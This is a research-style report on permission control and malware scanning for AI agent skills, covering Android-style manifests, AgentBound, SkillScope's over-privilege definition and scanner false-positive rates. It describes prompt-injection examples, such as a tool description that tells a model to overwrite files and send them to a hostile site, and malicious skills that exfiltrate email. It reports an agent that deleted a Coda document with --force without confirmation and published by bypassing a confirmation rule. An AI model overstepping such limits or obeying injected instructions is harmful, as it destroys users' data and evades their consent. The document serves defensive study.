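If a platform did start enforcing a skill manifest, Android's experience suggests that authors would switch to requesting more permissions than their skills need. The excess might even be larger than on Android, because an Android developer needs to cover one program, but a skill's author has to cover the routes that a model might take. A manifest that never causes a failure has to include every permission that any run could need, including runs on laptops and with models that the author has never tried. Adding a general permission for the shell and the network is much easier than working out that list, so a busy author would probably do that unless the marketplace objected to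 broad lists or a tool proposed narrower ones.

### Comparing what an app says it is for with what it can do

Stowaway could detect whether an app used a permission, but not whether the user would have expected it to. For example, a torch app that requests permission to read contacts and uses it has an accurate manifest. Three research groups addressed this problem by comparing apps' store descriptions with their permissions or code.

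Rahul Pandita and colleagues built WHYPER (*WHYPER: Towards Automating Risk Assessment of Mobile Applications*, 2013) to find sentences in an app's description that explain why it needs a permission. For example, a sentence about recording voice memos would explain the need for the microphone. The tool analyses each sentence's grammar and compares the result with actions and objects taken from Android's programming documentation. The researchers tested it against human annotations on 581 popular apps, covering three permissions (address book, calendar and audio recording). Average precision was 82.8% and average recall 81.5%, so it missed roughly one in five relevant sentences.

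AutoCog, by Zhengyang Qu and colleagues (2014), learned the associations from app descriptions instead of technical documentation, which helped it handle phrases that no manual would contain. It reached 92.6% precision and 92.0% recall across eleven permissions. When it was applied to 45,811 apps, only 9.1% had descriptions that accounted for all the permissions it checked. Most of the other apps were presumably not spying on anyone. Developers write store descriptions to attract users and leave out whatever seems obvious or dull.

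*Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (2014), by Alessandra Gorla and colleagues, compares apps that have similar descriptions instead of interpreting what each description permits. Their prototype, CHABADA, grouped more than 22,500 apps by the topics in their descriptions and looked within each group for apps that made sensitive API calls unusual for that group, such as a weather app that sends text messages. Without having seen any known malware, CHABADA flagged 56% of the malicious apps in a test. But unusual behavior isn't necessarily wrong, and the first weather app with a good reason to send messages would look suspicious too.

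All three tools had an early version of a problem that skills also have. A description states a purpose, but inferring permissions from it takes background knowledge that the text leaves out. The tools could still compare the description with something else, which was the manifest that Android enforced for WHYPER and AutoCog, and compiled code with recognisable calls for CHABADA. Most skills have no declared list of permissions, and when a skill has no scripts, its text is both the statement of purpose and the program, so a check can't find a contradiction between them.

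Skills have one advantage here because the body of SKILL.md describes a procedure, often naming the commands, and so usually contains much more about access than a store listing does. The old precision and recall figures are therefore a poor guide to how well a similar method would work on skills. They come from short marketing texts, a handful of permissions, and language tools that predate current models by about a decade.

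### The argument that Android's approach does transfer

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) adapts Android's design to Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, the programs that give agents tools such as web search or database access. Many of these servers run on the user's machine with all the agent's rights. The researchers collected 16 uses of agents from the literature, translated each into Android permissions, and compared these with the macOS permission model. They then dropped what made sense only on a phone and added a few desktop items, such as environment variables. The resulting vocabulary has 18 capabilities.

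A server's manifest names general capabilities, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. When the agent starts the server, each capability must be narrowed to specific resources, such as read-only access to one directory or connections to one web address. The user approves these specific permissions, and the software stops if the agent requests something outside the manifest. This is stricter than Android's internet permission because it also limits which hosts the server can reach.

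Each server runs in its own container, an isolated environment that starts with no privileges. The container holds only the approved folders and environment variables, and a firewall blocks every address not on the list. In the researchers' example, an attacker has altered a tool's description to instruct the model to overwrite each file it reads and send the contents to a hostile site. The model may well obey, but both steps fail because the file server has only read access and the web server can reach only the documentation site. The firewall filters by numeric addresses, which the container looks up at the start, so it can't distinguish between two sites that share an address.

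The researchers also tested whether these manifests could be written at scale. From a directory of about 6,000 servers, they chose the 300 with the most GitHub stars and were able to download 296. A language model read each server's code and documentation five times, and a stronger model merged the five drafts into one manifest. The researchers sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers for review. Those who responded judged 80.9% of the manifests correct as they stood and found no capability missing from the vocabulary. The figure is encouraging, though the developers who responded may not be typical and may not have run their servers under the manifests. In the security tests, the containers stopped most of the attacks by several malicious servers. The average delay was 0.6 milliseconds.

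AgentBound is good evidence that Android's design also works for agents, at least when there is a program to put in the container. Android relies on an app having its own process and code written in advance, and an MCP server has both. Release-notes has no process of its own, and the agent carries out its instructions on the laptop through the agent's own shell. If a skill came with a script, the script could run in a container like AgentBound's, but the instruction to run it would still be in the shared context.

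Pan and colleagues themselves object that AgentBound's rules cover servers but not the loading of instructions, yet they think Android's approach can still work for skills. They argue that a skill should carry permissions that its author declares and that the platform grants and checks throughout the run. Their system, SkillGuard, checks the agent's tool calls against a manifest of these permissions. In their tests, it made injected attacks succeed less often but did not stop them all.

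An enforced limit works regardless of what the skill's text says or how behavior varies between runs. If the session can reach only the company's chat server, no wording in SKILL.md can get the developer's SSH key to a stranger's website. The vagueness of prose is therefore not a good reason to reject manifests and give up this protection.

A check in this position can't assess the actions that fall within the limit. Bühler and colleagues call this the "semantic gap" and say that access control can't close it. Pan and colleagues likewise report that attacks got through when they needed only permissions the skill had already declared. Android has the same weakness, since an app with access to contacts can upload them all. The weakness probably matters more for skills, because their permissions tend to be broader and the skill's text determines how the agent uses them.

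### Which parts to keep

A skill with scripts is really two things, and Android's mechanism suits one of them much better than the other.

| Part of Android | A script that runs in its own process | Instructions that the model reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate identity | The operating system can supply one | None, because the text joins a shared context |
| Signed package | Fixes the code | Fixes the words, but not what the model does with them |
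| Named permissions | Work for files, hosts and credentials | Work for the actions that follow, if the check sits below the shell |
| Check outside the program | Works | Covers actions, but not influence on later reasoning |
| Dialog at the time of use | Works | Works, though the user may not know which skill led to it |

Android's default of denying whatever nobody has granted transfers to both columns, and so does putting the check where the skill can't reach it. These two features provided most of Android's protection while users ignored the permission screens. The manifest is worth copying once both are in place, but without them it would be another field that skill authors could leave blank.

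Tying a permission to one skill, as Android ties one to an app, is realistic today only for code that runs separately. For the rest, the practical equivalent is a coarser limit on the whole session. This limit would stop the release-notes skill from sending anything outside the company, but it wouldn't stop the agent from posting unreleased plans in the wrong channel on the permitted chat server.

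## Why can one action be proper for one request and excessive for another?

A limit on a whole session stays the same from one request to the next, but the access the job needs changes. If the developer asks for release notes and wants the team to see them, posting to the chat server is part of the job. If she wants to check a draft first, the same command with the same token publishes the notes before she has checked them.

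*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, accepted at the computer security conference CCS) defines over-privilege relative to the user's request and describes a tool of the same name that searches skills for it. One real skill in the paper, deep-work, keeps a record of a person's hours of concentrated work on her own computer. When she asks for a graph of the last seven days, the agent only needs to read the local records and draw the graph. But the skill also tells the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram, and to collect and send out details of the computer, its network settings and its command history.

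### The definition

An action of a sensitive type is over-privileged under a request if the request doesn't authorise it, or if the task can be completed without it. In symbols, a skill σ is over-privileged under a prompt p when

∃ a ∈ τ(σ, p) : type(a) ∈ 𝒯 ∧ (¬Auth(a, p) ∨ Unnec(a, σ, p))

- τ(σ, p) is the trace, the ordered list of actions that the agent takes when it follows the skill for this prompt. An action includes its target, as in "send this report".
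- 𝒯 is the set of sensitive action types: reading sensitive data, sending data out, running commands and making lasting changes.
- Auth(a, p) is true if the prompt authorises the action, including where its data comes from, where the data goes and any side effects.
- Unnec(a, σ, p) is true if the task doesn't need the action. To find out, one compares the trace with τ(σ ⊖ a, p), the trace of a second run in which a is removed or disabled and the rest of the skill is unchanged.

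The last term, CorePres ∧ GoalSat, combines two tests. CorePres holds if the second run keeps the main steps and external effects that the request calls for. GoalSat holds if the result still gives the user what she asked for, even if the wording differs.

An earlier version of the paper used only the necessity half. The authorisation half covers cases where, for example, a developer asks the agent to post the notes, the channel token has expired, and the agent uses her far more powerful main token instead. The notes can't go out without the main token, so using it counts as necessary, but she never agreed to that use.

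The definition is stricter than most users would be about actions they have permitted. Suppose the developer says the agent may read the linked issues if that helps. If the agent reads them and the notes would have been fine without them, the definition counts the reading as over-privileged. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) uses a looser standard, counting only authority beyond the "reasonably sufficient minimum" for the task, which seems closer to how people judge excess.

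### The repo-assistant and its two requests

Wu and colleagues illustrate the definition with a skill called repo-assistant, which analyses code repositories. In request A, the user wants an analysis that draws on the necessary context, with the report synchronised to a configured endpoint. In request B, she only wants the agent to inspect recent changes and summarise the risky commits locally.

| Action | Request A | Request B |
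| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspect the commits | Proper | Proper |
| Collect local context, such as environment files and recent command records | Proper | Excessive |
| Send the report to the endpoint | Proper | Excessive |

Under request B, the agent can inspect the commits and produce the summary without sending anything, so sending is unnecessary. It is also unauthorised, because the user asked for a local summary. Under request A, the endpoint would not receive the report she asked for if the agent skipped sending.

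The middle row of the table is less clear than it looks. The environment files may contain secret keys, and a request for "necessary context" doesn't obviously cover those. If the analysis is just as good without them, reading them is excessive under request A too.

Now suppose the developer tells the agent to draft notes for the new version and not to show anyone yet. Running `git log` is a sensitive type of action because it executes a command, but the notes she asked for depend on it. Posting the draft fails both tests, and so does reading the chat token, which the agent needs only for posting. Even saving the draft to a file could fail the necessity test if the agent could have shown her the text on screen.

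The case is harder if she just says "write up the new version". The skill's description says that it shares the notes, but her request doesn't mention sharing. Wu and colleagues derive authorisation from the user's task alone, so posting the notes would probably count as over-privileged. A team that installed the skill because it posts automatically would call that a false alarm. The disagreement is about whether choosing a skill also means agreeing to everything in its description, and the definition doesn't resolve that.

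### How SkillScope applies it

A log of an ordinary run isn't enough to apply this definition. As *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) points out, a trace shows what an agent accessed but not necessarily what it needed. SkillScope therefore runs the skill with and without the suspicious action, after some preparation:

1. It turns the skill into a graph. Each action becomes a node with a layer (instruction or code), an operation and an object, such as ⟨instruction, send, report⟩. Conditions get their own nodes, and edges record the order of steps, the flow of data, and calls to scripts and their returns. SkillScope parses scripts with ordinary program analysis, and uses a mixture of fixed rules and a language model for the prose.
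2. It picks out candidates. A language model compares each action with a profile of what the skill says it does, and drops the actions that clearly fit. An action that might be proper for some requests and not for others stays in.
3. It generates user tasks. For each candidate, SkillScope follows the graph from the skill's starting point to find chains of steps that reach the candidate, and a language model writes a request to match each chain. If the task needs a repository, SkillScope creates a toy one with a few files and commits.
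4. It runs each task twice in an isolated environment, once normally and once with the candidate removed. A language model then judges authorisation from the first run, and necessity by comparing the two.
5. It rewrites the skill so that a confirmed action runs only under a condition. The action isn't deleted, because a later request may need it.

For a skill that sends a report to Telegram, SkillScope might generate two tasks that ask only for a local report and two that ask for the report to be sent. It groups the tasks by this difference and derives a condition that separates the groups. The agent should send only if the user has explicitly asked to send or synchronise something, the content is the report, and the destination is Telegram. Otherwise, it should skip the step.

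### What it found

For the main test, Wu and colleagues selected 200 skills to cover different marketplaces, categories and kinds of operation. Two people labelled each skill, and a third settled disagreements. Half the skills had at least one over-privileged action. SkillScope flagged 95 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. Its precision (the share of flagged skills that were over-privileged) was 94.06%, its recall (the share of over-privileged skills it flagged) was 95%, and its F1 score, which combines the two, was 94.53%.

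The best of the six existing scanners in the comparison reached an F1 of 86.87%, but most of these scanners look for malicious skills, so the comparison was uneven. Tests that replaced one part of SkillScope are more informative. Its F1 fell to 79.22% when a model judged necessity without seeing the two runs, and to 73.74% when a model read the raw files instead of using the graph.

They then ran SkillScope on 68,312 valid skills from public marketplaces. It found possible over-privilege in 8,328 and confirmed it in 6,590, or 9.6% of all those tested. The excess came from the instructions in 5,541 of the confirmed skills and from code in 1,498, with 449 in both groups. (The earlier version of the paper gave a total of 7,039, which appears to count those 449 twice.) About 55% of the confirmed skills were classed as doing too much, such as running unneeded commands, and the rest as collecting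 or sending too much data.

Reviewers checked 300 of the confirmed skills and agreed with about 94% of the verdicts after weighting, which implies about 400 mistakes among SkillScope's 6,590 confirmations. In the smaller test, however, SkillScope wrongly flagged six of 100 harmless skills. At that rate across the whole collection, nearly 4,000 of the confirmations would be mistakes. Six errors are too few for a reliable projection, and the harmless skills in the test set may have been unusually difficult, since the sampling favoured variety. But the reviewers may have been more inclined to agree with SkillScope because their files included its explanation of each verdict. They didn't review skills that SkillScope had passed, so the review can't show how many it should have flagged.

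Finally, they rewrote the 95 skills that SkillScope had correctly flagged and ran them again. The number of cases in which an over-privileged action occurred during a task fell from 472 to 54, a drop of 88.56%, and all the legitimate tasks they tested could still be completed. The 472 exclude 35 cases that SkillScope missed. If those remained, the reduction across all known cases was about 82%.

The researchers also tried the rewritten skills on four commercial coding agents. Before the rewriting, 279 distinct over-privileged actions had occurred in the researchers' own environment.

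| Where the rewritten skills ran | Over-privileged actions remaining, of 279 |
| --- | --- |
| The researchers' own environment | 31 |
| Claude Code | 34 |
| Codex | 29 |
| Cursor | 38 |
| Trae | 27 |

The results are consistent, but Wu and colleagues didn't measure a separate baseline for each agent. Codex might never have performed some of the 279 actions even with the original skills, and these would be counted in the table as prevented by the rewriting. Wu and colleagues also approved all permission prompts in advance to isolate the effect of the new text, but a real user might have refused some of the actions with either version of the skills.

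### Who decides what the user authorised?

In SkillScope, a language model, GPT-5.1 by default, makes three judgments about each action in each task: whether the request authorised it, whether the main steps remained intact after the action was removed, and whether the user still got what she wanted. The model must give a reason and cite evidence from the run for each judgment on authorisation or necessity, and a program rejects incomplete or inconsistent answers. A judgment that passes these checks can still be wrong.

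The human labels give some idea of how often that happens. Of 230 proper uses of an action, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 33, or about one in seven. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 23 but missed more of the excessive uses, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrongly flagged 70. An auditor could tolerate these error rates, since a person can review the flagged cases. They would be more annoying in a system that blocked actions automatically.

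It is also unclear how well the authorisation half has been tested. The labelled set contains 507 over-privileged cases in both versions of the paper, although the later version added a second way for a case to qualify. The 737 labelled cases may therefore include no action that was needed but unauthorised, such as using the developer's main token.

The removal test can be misleading when a skill does the same thing twice. Suppose release-notes finds the last tag with `git describe` and then looks it up again on the code host's website. The task succeeds if either step is removed, so each looks unnecessary when tested alone, but the agent needs one of them. The second run may also succeed or fail by chance, for reasons unrelated to the missing action. Repeating both runs several times would help, but would take more time and compute.

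These judgments are all made without asking the user, so her request is the only evidence of what she authorised. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a task's wording can leave its scope ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for a broader scope than the user intended. It recommends that researchers measure wrongful denials and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. Wu and colleagues partly address wrongful denials by checking that legitimate tasks still finish.

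### Do the generated tasks resemble real requests?

SkillScope's generated tasks triggered 249 of the 261 chains of steps in the labelled set, which the researchers report as 95.40% coverage. This percentage measures coverage of the workflows written into the skills, so it doesn't show that the tasks cover 95% of what people ask for.

Recall on the 200 skills fell from 95% to 76% when SkillScope generated the same number of tasks from the skill's profile alone, without the graph. But a model writes each task to set off a particular chain, so the tasks are probably clearer than most requests. The annotators also built their own prompts from chains. A developer is more likely to type "can you do the release thing, Sam wants to look first", and SkillScope would need to judge correctly whether that allows a post to the team channel. She may also combine the skill with another one or rely on something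 she said an hour ago, and neither appears in the skill's graph.

For the same reason, the large survey doesn't measure how often over-privilege happens in practice. Of its 16,743 generated tasks, 7,033 (42%) led to an over-privileged action, but SkillScope only generates tasks that can reach a suspicious action, so ordinary use should produce a much lower rate.

### Does a condition in SKILL.md bind the agent?

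A condition written into a skill file is no more binding than any other instruction in the file. SkillScope leaves the agent's model to decide whether the current request satisfies the condition. If the excessive action is in a script, SkillScope splits the script into separate pieces, but the model still chooses which piece to run.

This choice makes sense because a fixed check for the word "send" would fail when the user writes "pass this on to Alex", while a model can understand both. But the model can also miss the condition among the surrounding instructions, which Wu and colleagues say is why some over-privileged actions remained. They attribute others to scripts that hadn't been separated cleanly.

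*No Attack Required* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also found this weakness in conditions that skill authors wrote themselves. The researchers tested 402 skills from ClawHub by generating harmless requests and looking for runs that broke a skill's own safety rules, and they found such runs for 120 skills (29.9%). Because their method searches for requests that cause trouble, 29.9% is the share of skills that can fail and doesn't measure how often runs fail.

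One of those skills manages documents in Coda, an online workspace. It requires "explicit user confirmation in interactive mode" before a deletion. When the user asked the agent to delete a document, the agent decided that it wasn't in interactive mode, added the `--force` option and deleted the document without asking. The skill also required a confirmation flag for publishing, but the publishing command it named didn't exist. In another run, the agent instead published the document without confirmation by sending a request straight to Coda's servers. A separate model had rated these rules as clear and well written.

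Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, confirmed that 34 of 216 runs of published skills broke rules, and concluded that the check must run outside the agent. Models may also misjudge what they are allowed to do. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of over-privilege in skills, found that when a tool lacks an optional feature, models treat this as permission to use a more powerful tool that has it.

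Even so, a written condition is worth including when a skill's author is honest. It works in any product that reads SKILL.md and needs no new software, and in Wu and colleagues' tests it removed most of the excess they had found. It's a poor defence against an author who wants the excess, since he can delete it in the next update.

### Why a list fixed at installation won't fit

An action is proper for a request if the request both needs and authorises it, and excessive otherwise. Suppose the list of permitted actions is fixed when the user installs the skill. To never block a proper action, the list must include every action that is proper for at least one request. Unless the same actions are proper for every request, the list will then also permit actions that are excessive for some requests.

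If the permission list for release-notes includes posting, it allows too much when the developer wants only a private draft. If the list leaves posting out, the skill can't post when she wants to tell the team. A more detailed list doesn't help, because both requests may involve the same server, channel and token. Requiring her approval before each post works for both requests, but she then has to answer every time and pay attention when she does. If the product saves her answer, the problem returns. In Pan and colleagues' SkillGuard, for example, a user's approval can add a permission for the whole session, so after she approves a post in the morning, the agent could post her private draft in the afternoon without asking.

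An agent can have far more access than a request needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that connects to GitHub using an older type of access token with the broad "repo" permission. The agent can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. A request to summarise last week's commits needs very little of this access.

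A new permission list for each request would avoid the problem in principle, but a person or program has to estimate what the request needs, and that estimate can also be too wide or too narrow. *PRISM* (2026) reports 88.7% accuracy in predicting which privileges a task needs, with 78.2% of tasks succeeding under the reduced access. Agents don't seem to be good at this without help. *From Procedures to Permissions* cites a benchmark, AuthBench, in which coding agents frequently left out permissions they needed and granted ones they didn't need.

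In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) argue that permissions should last only as long as the current task, and that no single source contains enough information to set them. Their system combines the user's intent, the workflow instructions, the tools' formal descriptions and the running environment. Each source controls only its own part of the permission, and the combined permission can be narrower than what the user has authorised but never broader. In the release-notes case, the skill could supply the procedure and the laptop could supply the address of the chat server, but only the developer's request could determine whether to post anything this time.

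## Why do scanners that read skill files flag so many harmless ones?

A scanner inspects a skill's files before anyone uses the skill, so it has to classify actions such as reading a token or contacting a server as legitimate or not without a user request to compare them with. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) collected the scan reports that ClawHub publishes for about 85,000 skills. NVIDIA's Skillspector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills, and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard reported at least one problem of high severity or worse in 28.0%.

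Most of skillspector's warnings are probably about harmless skills. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that about a fifth of ClawHub's listings were malicious in February 2026, during the ClawHavoc campaign. Even if that many skills were malicious and skillspector caught all of them, more than half of its warnings against installation would be false positives.

### What a scanner examines

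Suppose the release-notes skill gains a script that posts the notes to a chat server. The script reads the chat token from an environment variable, encodes it in base64 (a way of writing data in ordinary letters and digits) because the server requires that for logins, and sends it to the server with the notes. The code is routine, but most types of scanner would find something suspicious in it.

The simplest scanners search for text patterns. One rule might match any line that reads an environment variable with "token" in its name, and another might match any web request to an outside address. The scanner only compares characters, so it flags every matching line, whatever the line is for.

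Other scanners examine the structure of the code, such as which packages a script imports. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner of the same name that looks for combinations of packages that are rare in harmless skills. Its example combines Python's packages for web requests, base64 encoding and the operating system. The posting script would probably import all three.

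Data-flow analysis traces a value, such as a stored credential, from its source to a sink, where it leaves the machine, even if the value is changed along the way. Finding such a path is better evidence than finding the same steps separately, because it shows that the steps are connected. But the analysis can still flag a harmless skill, because logging in to a service also sends a stored credential over the network.

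SkillsMetric combines these methods with two others. One checks whether the text has the statistical properties of encoded or encrypted data, and the other compares what SKILL.md declares with what the code does. The total is

S = 0.15 × patterns + 0.20 × statistics + 0.30 × data flow + 0.15 × imports + 0.10 × mismatch + bonus

where each method gives up to 100 points. The bonus is 5 points if two methods other than statistics find something, and 10 if three or more do. SkillsMetric flags a skill at 25 points. It gives the maximum data-flow score to a credential that a script reads, encodes in base64 and sends over the web. The posting script does just that, so data flow alone would add 0.30 × 100 = 30 points and get release-notes flagged.

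A language model can read the prose and the code together, and may recognise that sending a chat token to a chat server is a login. Whether this reduces false positives depends partly on whether the model can discard the fixed rules' findings. In Cisco's Skill Scanner, the optional model can add findings or raise their severity, but can't remove any. When Yang, Ying and colleagues turned it on, the share of harmless skills flagged rose from 12.0% to about 17%. Skillspector runs a second pass in which the model discards findings it can't confirm. This lowered its false positive rate from 17.3% to 7.0% with Qwen3.6, but raised it to 22.2% with GPT-5.4, which added more false findings than it removed.

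### Three mistakes, shown on release-notes

For their USENIX Security paper *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed Skill Scanner's false positives by hand and found three causes.

Skill Scanner can flag harmless code because some of its rules match a function's name without checking what the function does. One code-injection rule matches any call to something named `compile()`, including Python's `re.compile()`, a harmless function that prepares a search pattern. If release-notes used `re.compile()` to find issue numbers in commit messages, the scanner would report a code-injection risk.

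It also treats documentation and tests as live code. Skill Scanner reported exposed credentials in example login requests and in tests with made-up keys such as "test-key-123". In release-notes, a page showing how to post to the chat server by hand or a test with an invented token could trigger the same alerts.

Finally, scanners flag ordinary operations work as an attack. Skill Scanner flagged a standard command for clearing a package cache as destructive, and a line that only imports a web-request function as an attempt to send data out. The release-notes skill might delete its temporary drafts with `rm -rf`, and its posting script needs an import line like the one Skill Scanner flagged.

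A scanner that parses the code can avoid the `compile()` mistake fairly easily. Documentation is harder to handle. A scanner for ordinary software can ignore the manual, but a skill scanner has to check SKILL.md because the agent follows it. Liu and colleagues labelled 632 vulnerabilities in the malicious skills they confirmed, and 84.2% were in SKILL.md files, compared with 8.5% in executable code. A scanner that skipped those files to avoid false positives would miss most of these vulnerabilities.

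### A real capability reported as malice

Many false positives occur because the scanner correctly detects what a skill can do but reports it as evidence of an attack. Yang, Ying and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven datasets. They examined up to three findings behind each false positive, 2,790 in all.

The most common cause, at 36% of findings, was access to credentials or to local data such as configuration files. For example, a scanner blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user, because it sends its API key to the ClawCall service. ClawCall had issued the key, so this was an ordinary login. Of the findings in this category, 47% involved normal use of a service, 39% involved routine handling of local files, and 14% were misreadings, such as a placeholder mistaken for a secret. The skill did access the data in the first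 two groups, which together make up about 31% of all findings.

A warning that release-notes "reads a token and sends it to an outside server" would be just as accurate. Whether that is a problem depends on who runs the server, which the skill's files may not show.

Some scanners also penalise skills for leaving out declarations. Differences between a skill's declared scope and its behavior accounted for 12% of the findings, and 18% of those were for missing explicit permission declarations. Seven in eight authors leave out the tool list, so a rule against missing declarations flags ordinary skills. One scanner's rule against undeclared network access matched 48.3% of the malicious skills and 29.3% of the harmless ones, so a match is only weak evidence of malice.

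Another 10% of findings came from text that sounded like an attempt to manipulate the agent. One scanner flagged a skill that told the agent not to ask for permission before the third phase of a task, although the instruction only moved the task along. These cases are difficult because malicious skills use similar wording. Liu and colleagues found an email skill that told the agent to copy messages to an attacker and not to ask the user's permission. A scanner therefore has to assess what the agent will do without asking.

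Scanners also flag some skills because they can't inspect them fully, for example when some code is missing. This was the reason for 6% of the findings.

Scanners can avoid confusing capability with malice by scoring them separately. Pandey and colleagues did this and judged four in five of the most exposed listings benign. SkillsMetric has only one score. When Chen and colleagues ran it on 138,133 published skills, it flagged 1.75% of them, and the top-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools, such as virus scanners. They scanned only SKILL.md files, so the results don't show how many of the skills have harmful scripts.

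### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu and colleagues also estimated how rare malicious skills are. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp, and narrowed them down in stages:

1. Fixed rules searched the instructions and scripts for 14 patterns, and a language model checked the instructions for manipulation. This left 4,287 suspects (4.4%).
2. The researchers ran each suspect several times in an isolated container, with a 60-second limit and fake credentials as bait. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address.
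3. Two researchers independently reviewed the logs and code of those 762. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection.

The paper compares this result with Skill Scanner and concludes that at most 1.1% of the skills the scanner flags are malicious. That limit assumes the scanner caught all 157 malicious skills. It implies that the scanner flagged about 14,300 skills (157 divided by 0.011), or roughly one in seven, though the paper doesn't give the number.

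The bound also assumes that every other flagged skill is harmless, which is doubtful. The researchers reviewed 413 unconfirmed suspects and classed 93.2% as containing dormant triggers that the short test hadn't activated. If that share holds for all the unconfirmed suspects, and every skill with a dormant trigger is malicious, the collection contains about 4,000 malicious skills and the bound no longer holds. But most of the 605 unconfirmed suspects that did something suspicious were harmless tools, such as password managers. It would be odd if suspects that did nothing suspicious were far more likely to be malicious than those that did.

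Some of the 157 may also be mislabeled. Yang, Ying and colleagues reviewed them again and confirmed only 95 as malicious. They judged 34 to be benign and put the other 28 in between, either because the author's intent was unclear or because the skill was risky but well meant. The marketplaces removed all 157, which Liu and colleagues treat as independent support for their labels. This support is fairly weak, since a marketplace has little reason to keep a listing that security researchers have reported.

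### How rarity turns a small error rate into mostly false alarms

When malicious skills are rare, even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. If π is the share of skills that are malicious, r the scanner's recall, and f the share of harmless skills it flags, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Yang, Fu and colleagues report a recall of 0.769 and a false-positive rate of 1.13% for their scanner, SkillGate. Suppose those rates held for a marketplace of 100,000 skills where 0.16% are malicious:

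- Of the 160 malicious skills, SkillGate flags 0.769 × 160, or about 123.
- Of the 99,840 harmless skills, it flags 0.0113 × 99,840, or about 1,128.
- Precision is 123 / (123 + 1,128), or about 10%.

So about nine in ten warnings would be false, even though SkillGate wrongly flags only about one harmless skill in 90. For half the warnings to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag only about one in 800 (0.12%).

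This calculation is only an illustration. The rates come from a test on 1,650 individual files, 150 of them malicious. A skill can contain several files, and each can set off a false alarm. The false-positive rate is an average of three runs, in which SkillGate wrongly flagged 7, 24 and 20 of the 1,500 harmless files. If recall stayed the same, precision would be about 21% in the best run and about 7% in the worst.

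The share of malicious skills matters even more than this variation, and it is uncertain:

| Assumed share of malicious skills | Precision at SkillGate's rates |
| --- | --- |
| 20%, as reported for ClawHub in February 2026 | 94% |
| 9.1%, as in SkillGate's own test | 87% |
| About 4%, if the dormant suspects are all malicious | 74% |
| 0.16%, using the 157 confirmed skills | 10% |
| 0.10%, using the 95 that survived a second review | 6% |

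A scanner could therefore be useful during a campaign like ClawHavoc and then produce mostly false alarms a few months later, after the marketplace has removed the malicious listings. For the same reason, the precision measured on a test set doesn't apply to a marketplace unless both have a similar share of malicious skills.

### What a stricter threshold costs

One possible remedy is to flag a skill only when the evidence is more serious. Skill Scanner grades its findings from "info" to "critical", and Yang, Fu and colleagues tested its fixed rules with the cut-off set at each grade. The last column of the table applies the 0.16% share to their results.

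| Flag at this severity or above | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged | Precision at 0.16% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Info | 82.0% | 86.5% | 0.15% |
| Low | 48.0% | 18.7% | 0.4% |
| Medium | 47.3% | 17.4% | 0.4% |
| High | 6.7% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Critical | 4.7% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Raising the scanner's cut-off from medium to high removes most false alarms, but the scanner misses 93% of the malicious files. Even at the strictest setting, nearly 99% of its warnings would be false if only 0.16% of skills were malicious. At the loosest setting, it flags harmless files slightly more often than malicious ones.

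The trade-off between catching malicious files and flagging harmless ones is less severe when the underlying score separates the two groups better. SkillGate first searches each file for 530 patterns, which on their own catch 90.0% of the malicious files but flag 27.1% of the harmless ones. It then sends the matching passages to GPT-5.4-mini, which decides whether to flag the file. This eliminates 389 of the 406 false alarms but misses about 20 more malicious files. Lowering SkillGate's threshold for the model's confidence from 0.70 to about 0.14 would raise recall to 0.824 and the false-positive rate to only 1.33%.

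Changing the model can have much the same effect as moving the threshold. Skill-vetter is a skill that guides a coding agent through a security review. In the test by Yang, Ying and colleagues, with Qwen3.6 it caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. With GPT-5.4 it caught 94.6% and flagged 30.8%.

A scanner can easily achieve a low false-positive rate by flagging almost nothing. ClawHub's rules flagged none of the 591 harmless skills in the test, but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. A claim of zero false positives, such as the one made for the verification tool SkillFortify, is therefore hard to interpret without the recall and the number of harmless skills tested. Skill authors can also evade scanners, so a skill that passes isn't necessarily safe.

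### One scanner, four tests

Published error rates depend heavily on the skills and settings in the test. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) and *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) also test Skill Scanner. The table compares all four tests of the scanner when run without its language model.

| Test | Flagging rule | Malicious flagged | Harmless flagged |
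| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang, Fu and colleagues | High severity or above | 10 of 150 (7%) | 19 of 1,500 (1%) |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Static analysis | 26 of 91 (29%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Yang, Ying and colleagues | High severity or above | 320 of 886 (36%) | 71 of 591 (12%) |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Default configuration | 73 of 80 (91%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |

Two of the tests used the same severity rule, but the scanner flagged nine times as large a share of harmless skills in one as in the other. This is probably partly because the tests differed in what they counted as harmless. Yang, Fu and colleagues used ordinary files from public repositories, whereas the 591 harmless skills used by Yang, Ying and colleagues included the 34 suspicious-looking ones that Liu and colleagues had called malicious. The tests may also have used different versions of the scanner.

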